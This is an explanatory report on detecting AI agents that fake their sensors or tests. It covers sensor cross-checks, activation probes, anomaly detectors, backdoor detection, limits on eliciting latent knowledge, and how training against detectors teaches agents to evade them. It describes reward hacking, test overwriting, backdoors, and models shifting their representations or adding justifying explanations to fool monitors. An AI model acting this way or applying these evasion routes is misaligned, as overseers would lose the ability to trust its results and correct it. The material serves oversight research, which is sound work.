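Christiano writes of these cases, "I'm only claiming that these failures are possible." He leaves open how probable they are and allows that the hopes behind the strategies may hold in practice. His standard suits a search for a method that works against any AI, however capable, but overseers of a particular robot need to know what that robot can do.

Most ways of defeating a cross-check require an AI to find every sensor, predict what each would show, and falsify them all consistently. An agent of limited ability may manage only some of this. Suppose it has an even chance of fooling each of five kinds of sensor. If its successes are independent, it fools all five about 3% of the time. The estimate depends heavily on independence. A method that fools one camera may also fool others, so a camera, a scale and a heat probe are more useful than a dozen cameras.

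Using several kinds of sensor can deter even an agent that is able to fool them all, because fooling each kind takes more work. Suppose guarding the diamond properly takes an agent 300 steps, and fooling each kind of sensor takes 100. Tampering is the shorter way to a good score if there is only one kind of sensor, but with four kinds it takes 400 steps, so an agent that prefers the shorter route will guard the diamond. If the agent can't guard the diamond at all, tampering is its only way to score well, so overseers should watch most closely when a task may be beyond the agent.

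Hidden sensors are most likely to catch agents whose rewards have never depended on them, such as the hovering claw or a planner scored only on known sensors. To preserve this advantage, overseers can keep some sensors out of the reward and off the agent's network, and move them between runs. They can also carry out random inspections. When sensors disagree, overseers can save the record as a training example for detectors that read the agent's internal computations.

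Cheap sensors do little against an agent that can make one convincing physical fake or reach the computer that receives all the readings. To detect the fake, overseers need an instrument that measures something the fake lacks. If the agent can reach the computer, at least one instrument has to report to overseers by a route the agent cannot tamper with, even if that is only a person reading a dial.

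## Reading tampering from a model's internal computations

An AI that swaps a vault's diamond for a glass copy can fool every camera, but if it planned the swap, it has probably computed somewhere that the real diamond is gone. Overseers who can read its internal computations could look for that information directly, without relying on traces in the room or the recording.

Suppose a model that predicts measurements accurately is given two plans, one that guards the diamond and one that replaces it with glass, and correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond either way. Under the second plan, the picture depends on the glass copy, so the model probably has to represent the copy in some form to predict the picture accurately. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models trained to withhold facts, since a model has to represent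 a secret internally to use it.

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. The usual tool for reading them is a *linear probe*, which calculates

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

where z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations of one layer. Researchers choose the weights, w, and the constant, b, so that the score separates two groups of labeled examples. With tampering, the labels are the problem. Overseers can't label the cases that fooled them, so they have to train the probe on other cases and hope that it still works on those.

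### Why fake positives might look different inside

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research see reason to hope that a model's internal computations can reveal tampering. They argue that failed tampering often leaves contradictory measurements, whereas a failure without tampering usually makes all the measurements look bad. A model that predicts the results of a tampering plan may therefore represent the chance of being caught, even when it expects the plan to succeed.

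They are not sure that this idea is fully coherent, and some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when the attempt fails. The method also can't distinguish an AI that tampers with the sensors from one that protects them against a thief who tries to tamper, because the sensors could have given contradictory readings in both cases.

The other reason is that agreement between measurements has a different cause when they are faked. A camera and a scale normally agree because there is a diamond on the pedestal, but in a fake positive they agree because someone arranged both readings. Suppose overseers had a tool with a complete explanation of how the model makes its predictions in trusted cases. They could give it the steps by which the model predicted the camera's reading and use it to deduce the scale's. In a real positive, the tool would find the familiar step that represents a diamond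 and deduce the right weight, which it could not do in a fake positive because it would not find that step.

No such tool exists, and the idea may fail even in principle. The model might predict each sensor separately, without computing whether the diamond is there. It might also handle hard cases differently from trusted ones, so that an honest but complicated plan would look as unfamiliar as one that tampers with the sensors.

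### The Redwood datasets

Roger and colleagues built four text datasets to test these ideas. Each has a trusted set and an *untrusted set* of harder cases. Detectors could train on the measurements in both sets, but the researchers used the untrusted set's ground truth only for scoring.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Outcome | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | A short Python program | The diamond is still in the vault | Three checks of the vault's contents |
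| Stories | An AI's plan to earn a set profit | The money is in the bank account | The bank's website, a call to the bank, and the transaction records |
| Text properties | A text and a list of conditional edits | The last condition on the list is met | Three properties of the edited text |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, its tests and a proposed solution | The solution is correct | The test results |

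In the vault dataset, the vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector's code runs first, then a robber's. Here is one example of each kind of positive.

| | Real positive | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Protector's code | Adds a piece of shiny glass | Adds a rock as hard as a diamond and overrides the other two checks |
| Robber's code | Takes the last item, which is the glass | Takes the last item, which is the diamond |
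| Shine matches a diamond? | Yes | Yes |
| Hardness matches a diamond? | Yes | Yes |
| Contents list a diamond? | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond in the vault? | Yes | No |

Without the rock, the hardness check would fail while the other two passed. That is the kind of evidence failed tampering can leave.

The researchers generated these programs from 29 easy templates and 76 hard ones. The easy templates never produce fake positives, so the trusted set included only programs made from them. The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% were real positives, 10% were fake positives, 35% failed every check, and 15% gave mixed results.

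The other datasets are less like a tampered sensor. In the function dataset, a fake positive is a wrong solution that passes its tests, such as a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first, tested only on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Those tests are weak, but nobody has interfered with them. In the stories, GPT-4 produced the labels both for what an auditor would find and for whether the money was really there, so the "ground truth" is GPT-4's output.

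For each dataset, the researchers trained a language model with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements. In predicting whether all the measurements would look good, the models reached AUROCs of 0.93 for the vault, 0.91 for the stories, 0.80 for the functions and 0.75 for the text properties. The last two are fairly weak, which matters because the approach depends on an accurate predictor.

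Asking a chatbot whether the diamond is there would probably solve some of these datasets. Roger and colleagues didn't rely on this method because they expected it to fail in the cases that matter most, where a model understands a plan better than people do. A model trained on human writing would tend to answer with what a person would believe.

### Four ways to train a detector

**Probing for evidence of tampering** trains a probe to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted cases in which the sensors disagree. Overseers know that the trusted cases involve no tampering and assume that the others involve some. They hope the probe will also respond to tampering that fooled every sensor. If a robot's sensors disagree too rarely to provide enough training cases, people could stage partial tampering to create more.

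**Dirtiness probing** trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives. Most untrusted positives are real, so the probe learns mainly to recognize hard cases. The method helps only if fake positives differ from trusted positives even more than hard, real ones do.

**Probing after concept erasure** first removes information about whether all the measurements look good, then trains a probe on the trusted set using what remains. For example, a hypothetical model might have two activations, where the first tracks the measurements and the second tracks the diamond.

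| Case | Activations | Value after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, diamond present | (4, 3) | 0.5 |
| Trusted, diamond gone | (−4, −3) | −0.5 |
| Untrusted, real positive | (4, 3) | 0.5 |
| Untrusted, fake positive | (4, −3) | −4.6 |
| Untrusted, at least one bad measurement | (−4, −3) | −0.5 |

Before erasure, a probe trained on the trusted set could use either activation, since both predict the label correctly there. If 80% of the untrusted positives are real, their average is (4, 1.8). The other untrusted cases average (−4, −3). Erasure removes the direction between these averages, which is (8, 4.8), and leaves a single value, −0.51z₁ + 0.86z₂. In the trusted cases, a higher value still means a diamond, and the fake positive's value is now far below the real one's.

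If the untrusted set had no fake positives, the erased direction would be (8, 6). Both trusted cases would have a value of 0, so the probe would have nothing to learn from. This may help explain why the technique outperformed the other two probes on the vault only when fake positives were common relative to real ones.

**Exclusion fine-tuning** retrains the whole model. The model may predict that all the checks will pass because it has computed either that the diamond is there or that someone overrode the checks. The technique stops training this combined prediction on untrusted positives but continues to train it on all other cases. This is meant to make the prediction depend only on the diamond, which is all the remaining cases require, but that is probably not why the technique works. A simpler version that trained only the combined prediction, also without the untrusted positives, had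 an AUROC of 0.90 on the vault, against 0.89 for the full technique.

### What the experiments found

The researchers compared these techniques with simple baselines, such as training the whole model on only the trusted set or on all the measurements as if they were true.

| Technique | Vault | Stories | Text properties | Function correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of tampering | AUROC 0.93 | Best result, but far from perfect | Clearly better than the baselines | No gain |
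| Dirtiness | AUROC 0.91 | Better than the baselines | Better than the baselines | No gain |
| Concept erasure | Better than the baselines | Better than the baselines | No clear gain | No gain |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | AUROC 0.89 | Failed | No clear gain | No gain |

The practical ceiling on the vault is a probe trained on the ground truth. It is unclear how much room for improvement remains, because Roger and colleagues write in one place that none of the four techniques came close to that ceiling and in another that all four did. With an AUROC of 0.93, the probe still ranks a random fake positive as more genuine than a random real one about 7% of the time.

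Overseers also need to set a threshold without knowing which cases are fake. The researchers modeled the scores of all untrusted positives as a mixture of two bell curves and took one of them to represent the fakes. They aimed to miss 5% of the fakes, and the evidence probe missed 3.8%. At that miss rate, if the two curves were equally wide, an AUROC of 0.93 would mean that the probe also flagged about 38% of the real positives.

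The vault detectors did about as well on programs built from templates they had not seen in training. They also did about as well after the researchers replaced Python's keywords with random letters, so they were not just recognizing suspicious words.

More seriously, the evidence probe failed on a variant of the stories with an added passage stating whether the auditor's findings would be inconsistent and whether there would be signs of tampering. A probe can separate trusted cases from mixed ones by learning whether overseers would *notice* tampering rather than whether any took place. An AI planning to tamper is likely to compute whether overseers would notice, since its success depends on going undetected. Training an entire model on the comparison instead of just a probe worked much better, with some versions reaching AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95.

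The poor results on functions and text properties may be due more to the datasets than to the techniques. In both datasets, measurements are often mixed even without tampering. A function with an ordinary bug, for example, passes some tests and fails others, so mixed results are not evidence of tampering. The researchers could not determine whether the techniques or the datasets caused the poor results.

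The vault scores also don't show whether the detectors respond to tampering or just to a missing diamond. In half of the generated programs, the diamond was safe, but at least one check would have passed without it. The researchers used these programs for training but excluded them from the tests. Either kind of detector would be enough to deny an agent credit for a fake, but only one that responds to tampering would reveal an agent that guards the diamond and also interferes with the sensors.

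These hand-built tests included no attempts to evade detection. Newer benchmarks cover a wider range of behavior. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines eleven public reward-hacking datasets, totaling 92,761 rows, and includes reward tampering as one category.

### Flagging unusual computations

A detector can also work without any examples of tampering. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for cases that a model processes differently from trusted ones, whatever the reason. This suits tampering that nobody has foreseen, but it can also flag honest work that is unusual.

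A standard measure of unusualness is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each activation normally varies. If the activations vary independently, its square is

D² = Σ ((z − μ) / σ)²

where μ is an activation's average over the trusted set and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose two activations both average 10, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. A case with values of 13 and 15 has D² = 3² + 1² = 10. The first activation contributes nine times as much as the second, although it is closer to its average.

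Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors of this kind. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The trusted set contained easy questions with names from Alice's group. The detectors then had to pick out the questions with names from Bob's group among hard questions with new names.

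No detector worked across all models and tasks. The best one had an average AUROC of 0.94 on Mistral but only 0.79 on Llama, and it had an advantage over many others because it could examine all the unlabeled test cases together before scoring them. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average AUROCs were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Combining detectors might not help much, since Johnston and colleagues found that tasks hard for one detector were usually hard for the others.

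They also found that an earlier version of the test was too easy because it used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by reacting to an unfamiliar name. With 16 names in each group, detectors did worse on most tasks. Overseers of a robot could make the same mistake if, for example, all their trusted runs took place in one room and all the suspect runs in another.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes can be highly accurate while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept they are meant to detect. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned AI, gives the example of deception probes that may react to high-stakes vocabulary or villainous characters.

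It is also uncertain how well deliberately trained faults represent real ones. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a study in which simple prompting removed most of the behaviors that researchers had trained into their models. If an agent learned to tamper because tampering was rewarded, the behavior may be harder to remove and may involve different internal computations.

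### Comparing cases by disturbing the model

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use a method that doesn't read activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects its performance on different cases. If two cases depend on the same internal mechanisms, performance on them should rise or fall together.

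For each case, the method changes the model's weights in several ways and records the *loss* after each change, which here measures how far the changed model's answer has moved from the original model's. It then correlates the losses for a new case with those for each trusted case, and treats the new case as suspicious if the average correlation is low. In this invented example, four changes to the weights move the loss above or below its average.

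| Change to the weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Correlation with the trusted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted case | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | |
| Normal new case | +3 | −2 | +1 | −2 | 0.97 |
| Anomalous new case | +1 | +2 | −1 | −2 | 0.30 |

The main tests used *backdoors*, hidden behaviors that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. On an image classifier with one backdoor, the basic version of the method had an AUROC of 0.984. It also outperformed detectors that read activations in language models.

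| Language model backdoor | Best detector that reads activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase triggers it | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| The user's profession triggers it | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to keep the activations looking normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last result is less impressive than it looks, because the attacker in that test had trained the backdoor to fool a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, not functional attribution.

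The method tolerates some mistakes in the trusted set. When Keenan and colleagues added images containing the backdoor's trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.979 at 1% contamination, 0.971 at 2% and 0.931 at 5%. Adding images with a different backdoor's trigger had almost no effect. This is reassuring for overseers who might have let a few tampered runs into their trusted set, although the AUROC of a version designed for image classifiers fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878 at 5%.

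The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on an arithmetic task. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, so this result does not show that the detector can ignore the difference between easy and hard questions, which is the harder problem that Johnston and colleagues set.

Functional attribution is slow. With 1,000 changes to the weights, it took about 12 seconds per case on a language model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that read activations. At that speed, 10,000 episodes would take about 33 hours on one processor. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using functional attribution only on the cases that detector flags.

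Tampering may also be harder to isolate than a backdoor. The theory behind the method is that a hidden mechanism must rely on weights that matter little for normal behavior, because otherwise it would disrupt that behavior. But a robot that swaps a diamond for glass uses the same seeing, planning and gripping skills as it does for honest work. Only the purpose differs, and nobody has shown that this difference would lower the correlations enough for the method to detect the tampering.

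### Evidence from video and robots

Nearly all of this research uses text or single images. The closest test on video, *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026), used only two clips, one of a bowling ball hitting the pins and one of a ball rolling into the gutter. The model it studied, which labels human actions, labeled both "bowling". But the difference between the model's internal representations of the two clips grew from about 75 at the sixth of its twelve layers to more than 250 at the last.

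Chereddy takes this as a sign that the model represents success and failure even though its task doesn't require it to. With a single pair of clips, the difference could also reflect the lighting, the bowler or the camera angle. A linear probe separated the two clips with 100% accuracy from the first layer, but Chereddy rejects that result as a superficial match. A convincing test would need many pairs of clips that look alike but end differently.

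Some robotic systems include a *world model*, which predicts what the robot will observe next. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) tests whether a world model's prediction error, or "surprise", reveals false camera images. It compares the predicted and actual observations as activations. In 498 clips, a single false frame always raised the error, by a factor of 23 to 132. When every frame was false and consistent with the others, the error rose by a factor of only 2.8 to 5.6, and the detector caught 42% to 59% of these clips at a 5% false alarm rate.

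An outside attacker supplied the false images in that test. Surprise would probably work even less well against a robot that planned the deception itself. Its world model would have predicted the false picture as part of the plan, so the picture would match the prediction. Overseers would need a separate world model that predicts what should happen if the robot does its task honestly.

### What training on answers cannot guarantee

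If an AI represents the truth about the vault, overseers might simply train it to report that truth. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that one broad family of training methods cannot guarantee success. Their theorem depends on several definitions:

- A fact is *latent* for the overseers if they can't observe it directly, such as whether the stone on the pedestal is really a diamond.
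- An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one that the AI considers most likely.
- An agent is *robustly capable* over a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them.
- An *evaluation simulator*, like the misleading reporter in Christiano's counterexamples, gives the answer that the evaluator would consider correct.

In symbols, an answer y to a question about Y is honest if

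P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

for every other possible answer y′, where P stands for the agent's own beliefs. An honest agent can be wrong. But Friedl and colleagues show that, in suitable settings, an agent that is capable enough and has enough information will be honest exactly when it is truthful. This makes it tempting to reward true answers and expect honesty to follow.

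The obstacle is that an evaluator can reward only what it believes to be true. Suppose an evaluator judges every training case correctly but would not recognize a perfect glass copy.

| Case | Diamond present? | Evaluator's belief | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: diamond guarded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: obvious theft | No | No | No | No |
| Later: perfect copy | No | Yes | No | Yes |

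Both agents give the same answers throughout training, so they earn the same reward. If the training method depends only on behavior and doesn't favor one equally capable agent over another, it may produce either one. The theorem generalizes this to any case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some situation outside it.

A second theorem covers evaluators who do make mistakes in training. If an agent can learn to predict those mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. For example, if an evaluator is fooled by every picture with a mirror, and such pictures make up 2% of the cases, honest answers earn at most 98% of the reward, while a simulator earns all of it. Random mistakes don't create this problem, because the agent can't predict which cases the evaluator will misjudge, so the honest answer is still its best guess.

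The result about flawless evaluators rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does not estimate how likely an honest agent is. A method that produced one 999 times out of 1,000 would be consistent with the theorem. Training might also favor honesty for reasons unrelated to reward. If reporting a belief takes less computation than simulating an evaluator, training might produce an honest agent more readily. However, language models already predict human opinions well.

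Researchers could also try to make the two agents behave differently in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) exposes a language model to evaluators of varying quality and tells it which standard applies. After training, users ask for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. This might make honest answers more likely, but the model still has to extrapolate to an evaluator it never encountered.

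The theorem does not cover training that uses a model's internal computations. If a probe could read what an agent believes, overseers could reward answers that match those beliefs, and the honest agent and the simulator would no longer earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues list this approach as future work.

However, probes face a similar ambiguity. In the trusted set, the measurements look good exactly when the diamond is there, so a probe trained only on that set might detect either the diamond or good-looking measurements. On the Redwood stories, probes trained this way tended to rate fake positives as more genuine than real ones, with AUROCs well below 0.5. The better techniques added information that the trusted set lacks, such as examples of measurements that disagree. A method that doesn't need such labels might also avoid the ambiguity. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*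 (2026) compares a model's internal responses to the correct and wrong options in a multiple-choice question to find out which answer the model recognizes. This method is meant for models that haven't been trained to evade it.

### Compared with examining the footage

These detectors look for the cause of tampering inside the system that planned or predicted it, whereas camera forensics looks for traces of tampering in the recording. They may therefore catch deceptions that leave no trace in the recording, such as replacing a diamond with a glass copy, because a model that predicted the video from the plan may still represent the glass.

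These methods can also work earlier than forensic analysis, which can begin only once there is footage. The Redwood techniques need only a description of the planned actions, not the resulting measurements, so overseers could check a plan before the robot carries it out. This is particularly useful when a successful deception would be dangerous or hard to reverse.

However, an agent that tampers by accident, like the hovering claw, may have nothing in its activations for a probe to find. Probes are better suited to agents that have to predict the real outcome to hide it.

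The main practical limit is access to the model. Probes require its activations, and functional attribution requires its weights and enough computing power to run it hundreds of times. Overseers who have only the footage could train their own model to predict measurements from a record of the agent's actions, which is close to what Roger and colleagues did. But that model would have to interpret the actions well enough to detect a deception, and an advanced agent's plans may be too complicated for it. Outside auditors would then need the developer to give them access to the agent itself.

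## What happens when agents are trained against the detector

Once overseers have a working detector, they will probably want to use it in training. The simplest way is to withhold an agent's reward whenever the detector raises an alarm. Tampering that the detector misses still earns the full reward, so this training can produce an agent that tampers in ways the detector misses. The agent may do this without planning to evade the detector.

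### Selection without intent

Developers often train an agent to maximize

average reward − β × drift

Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's mix of behavior has moved from its starting point. A large β keeps the agent close to where it began, and a small β lets it pursue reward more freely. Luo and colleagues use the known result that the best solution to this problem multiplies the starting probability of each possible run by exp(reward / β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

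In an invented example, a robot tampers with its sensors in 14.1% of runs, and a detector catches 90% of that tampering. Tampering earns nothing if it is caught and as much as success if it isn't. Here, β is 0.5.

| Outcome | Reward | Before training | exp(reward / β) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.6 | 17.2% | 3.32 | 36% |
| Caught tampering | 0 | 12.7% | 1.00 | 8% |
| Uncaught tampering | 0.6 | 1.4% | 3.32 | 3% |
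| Other failure | 0.1 | 68.7% | 1.22 | 53% |

The penalty reduced total tampering from 14.1% of runs to about 11%. But the detector's recall fell from 90% to about 73%, although the detector had not changed and no agent had planned anything. As a result, undetected tampering doubled, while overseers who only counted alarms would see tampering fall by more than a third.

The gap widens with stronger training. At β = 0.2, caught tampering falls to 2.5% of runs, uncaught tampering rises to 5.6%, and recall is only 31%. As β approaches zero, only successes and uncaught tampering remain, at 92.5% and 7.5% of runs. Both earn the same reward, so training cannot change their original ratio.

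This happens only if the detector's misses follow a pattern. If it instead misses a random tenth of every kind of tampering, each kind earns 0.06 on average, so training doesn't favor any evasive behavior. At β = 0.5, recall stays at 90% and uncaught tampering falls from 1.4% to 1.0% of runs. A detector with unpredictable errors may therefore be safer to train against than a more accurate one that consistently misses some kinds of tampering.

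The formula only changes the relative frequency of behaviors the starting agent already shows at least occasionally, but real training can also create new ones. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) compares training with natural selection but notes that mutations arise whether or not they help the organism, while most AI training changes behavior in the direction that increases reward. Training can therefore produce evasion as well as favor evasion that already exists.

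### The rule tested on robots

Luo and colleagues tested the rule on the robot that had to open the middle drawer. Their reward model, Robometer, estimates the probability of success from eight frames of a run. Before training, successful runs scored 0.64 on average, and runs that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.61. The average over all runs was 0.32, because most failures made little progress.

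The formula predicts that, under gentle training, an outcome will become more common if its average reward exceeds that of the runs it can replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer run could replace any other kind of run, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures should have increased. They rose by 10.2 and 10.9 percentage points, respectively. When the researchers instead based the reward on the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, so the judge had caused the problem rather than the training method.

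The effect carried over to a physical arm. The researchers trained each policy in simulation and then ran 120 trials for each kind of reward.

| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with the repair described below | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Opening the wrong drawer exploits a visual judge but is not sensor tampering. The formula depends only on rewards, though, so it should apply equally to tampering that a detector fails to penalize.

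A second judge had the same weakness. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score a robot's progress from 1 to 5 from video. Most existing robot videos show successes, so they created failures by cutting videos short and by pairing successful videos with instructions for a different task. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the larger RoboReward model still gave wrong-drawer failures the same average score as successes. Training against it raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points and successes by 5.9.

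Lee and colleagues had found a strong correlation (0.83) between a judge's accuracy on recorded runs and the performance of robots trained against it. The drawer results are consistent with this, since success did rise, but they show that one kind of failure can spread even when the judge's average accuracy is high and success is rising.

### A check before training, and a repair

The formula needs only the starting agent's behavior, so overseers can apply it before they train anything:

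1. Run the starting agent a few hundred times.
2. Label each run as a success, the failure of concern, or another failure.
3. Score every run with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if the failure of concern scores higher on average than the runs it could replace.

Luo and colleagues' predictions held in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of them before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a similar cube lay nearby. They predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The check took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

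Step 2 is the difficult step for tampering because the labels must come from a source the agent has not fooled. Overseers could physically inspect the result of each run, which is practical for a few hundred runs but not for thousands. The check also provides no information about kinds of tampering the starting agent never tries.

If the check fails, gentler training only slows the problem, so the reward has to change. In simulation, Luo and colleagues moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, re-rendered the pictures, and gave them to Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then didn't show in the pictures and earned no extra reward. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points. In the vulnerable stacking arrangement, success rose from 19% to 82%, and there were no more wrong stacks.

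A cruder rule, which gave no reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawers because successful robots also nudged neighboring drawers. Rendering the final scene through a new virtual camera could probably remove the reward for some camera tampering too, since the agent would gain nothing by covering or turning the original camera. But a replica in the scene would still appear in the new image, and physical laboratories can't use this method.

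### The overlap that no detector can remove

Even a perfectly designed detector has a limit, which depends on how similar honest and tampered records are. Researchers worked out this limit for telling AI-written text from human writing, but the mathematics applies to any two kinds of records. Let P(x) be the probability of record x when the agent is honest, and Q(x) its probability when the agent has tampered. The *total variation distance* between them is

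TV = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 if the two kinds of records are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, give the limit as

recall − false alarm rate ≤ TV

This follows from treating a detector as a list of the records that raise an alarm. Its recall is the sum of Q over the list, and its false alarm rate is the sum of P over the list. Recall minus the false alarm rate is greatest when the list contains exactly the records that are more likely with tampering than without it, and that maximum is TV. Here is an invented example.

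| What the record contains | Honest | Tampered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 70% | 55% | −15 |
| A brief gap | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Odd lighting | 8% | 13% | +5 |
| A gap and odd lighting | 2% | 12% | +10 |

TV is 0.15. Flagging the last two kinds of record gives a recall of 25% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and the difference of 15 percentage points is the maximum possible at this TV. If the overseers can tolerate only 1% false alarms, no detector can catch more than 16% of the tampering. AUROC can be at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.64 here.

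*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that the overlap is a property of the evidence, not of the detector. A better algorithm can approach the limit but not exceed it. If training makes tampered records more like honest ones, the total variation distance (TV) between them falls, and the limit tightens for every current or future detector that uses the same records.

However, an agent can fool one detector without making the records identical. It may remove only the signs that this detector uses, so another detector could still work well. Overseers can also change the evidence. For a glass diamond, the TV may be near 0 with a camera alone but near 1 with a camera and a scale. Schnell points out that adding evidence to what the detector already has can't make the best possible detector worse.

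### How evidence adds up over many frames

A small difference in each frame can become obvious over a whole recording. Suppose some feature appears in 50% of honest frames and 60% of tampered ones, independently from frame to frame. The total variation distance (TV) between a single honest frame and a single tampered one is only 0.1. The best detector counts the frames that contain the feature and raises an alarm when there are too many.

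| Frames | Alarm when the count reaches | False alarm rate | Recall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 0.10 |
| 25 | 14 | 34% | 73% | 0.39 |
| 100 | 55 | 18% | 87% | 0.68 |
| 400 | 220 | 3% | 98% | 0.96 |

If δ is the difference per frame, the gap between the two average counts after n frames is nδ, and each count varies randomly by about √n / 2. The gap is therefore about 2δ√n times the random variation. If δ halves, the overseers need four times as many frames to detect the gap equally well. Chakraborty and colleagues prove more generally that the number of independent samples needed grows in proportion to 1/δ². They also show that the overlap between the two kinds of records shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows.

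Training against the detector can make δ smaller. If it fell from 0.1 to 0.02, the detector would need 10,000 frames to do what it previously did with 400. At 30 frames per second, that is about five and a half minutes of video instead of 13 seconds. If δ fell to zero, more video would not help.

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that the 1/δ² result also assumes independent samples and exact knowledge of both distributions. Neighboring video frames are far from independent. If a misplaced shadow stays the same for the entire recording, 400 frames provide little more evidence than one. Random changes in the lighting can help because each change produces partly new evidence.

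Overseers can also pool evidence across runs. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of judging a social media account by many posts instead of one. Similarly, overseers might be confident that some of an agent's 400 runs involved tampering without being able to say which ones.

### Monitors used during training

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied how well detectors keep working during training in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems in an environment where it could overwrite the tests that judged its work. This is a software form of sensor tampering, since the tests then show a success that did not happen. Without a detector, the model learned to cheat in all ten training runs.

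The researchers then penalized the model whenever a detector raised an alarm. They tried two detectors, a probe that read the model's activations and a larger language model that judged its answers. Both were accurate before training, with thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate, but the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

For comparison, they made artificial detectors by taking the correct labels and flipping some at random. Artificial detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time matched or outperformed the realistic ones, even when the realistic ones had been at least as accurate before training. Random mistakes gave the model no pattern to exploit. The researchers also compare the expected rewards with a 90% accurate detector. Code that ran earned 0.5, passing the tests earned 3, and an alarm cost 3:

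- Cheating: 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8
- An honest attempt, with a 35% chance of success: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first cheated in ways that the probe had never detected. Later, its internal representations shifted so that the probe also gave lower scores to cheating it would once have caught. When the model was trained against the judge, its cheating answers increasingly included explanations that made them look legitimate. An explanation followed the code in 5% of cheating answers without the judge and 29% with it.

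Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating, while strong ones suppressed it but encouraged the model to evade the probe. In 40% of runs under the strongest setting, the model gave only wrong answers while it learned to lower the probe's score. Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalizing them, prevented the shift in representations, but the model could still learn the kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start.

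More capable judges kept more of their accuracy during training, although all the judges had performed similarly beforehand. Easier problems reduced cheating because honest attempts earned rewards more often. Without a detector, the model cheated in 60% of runs on the easiest set, compared with 100% on the hardest.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In a medical chat, where the model had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, improved detectors reduced this behavior to the level of a model trained without an incentive to agree. In a task of writing short biographies, an improved judge stopped the model from making up facts, but the best probe barely helped. The probe had detected 68% of fabrications in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned. No method removed all the cheating without some loss of performance.

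### When the alarms stop

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) had better results in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. Before their model had learned to cheat, they prepared a detector using examples of cheating written by another model. On 553 answers from a later version that did cheat, the detector caught every cheating answer and raised 14 false alarms. They then retrained the original model, lowering its reward whenever the detector raised an alarm. Cheating stayed near zero in all three training runs, even after twice the usual amount of training. The detector still recognized nearly all the known examples of cheating when the researchers ran them through the trained model.

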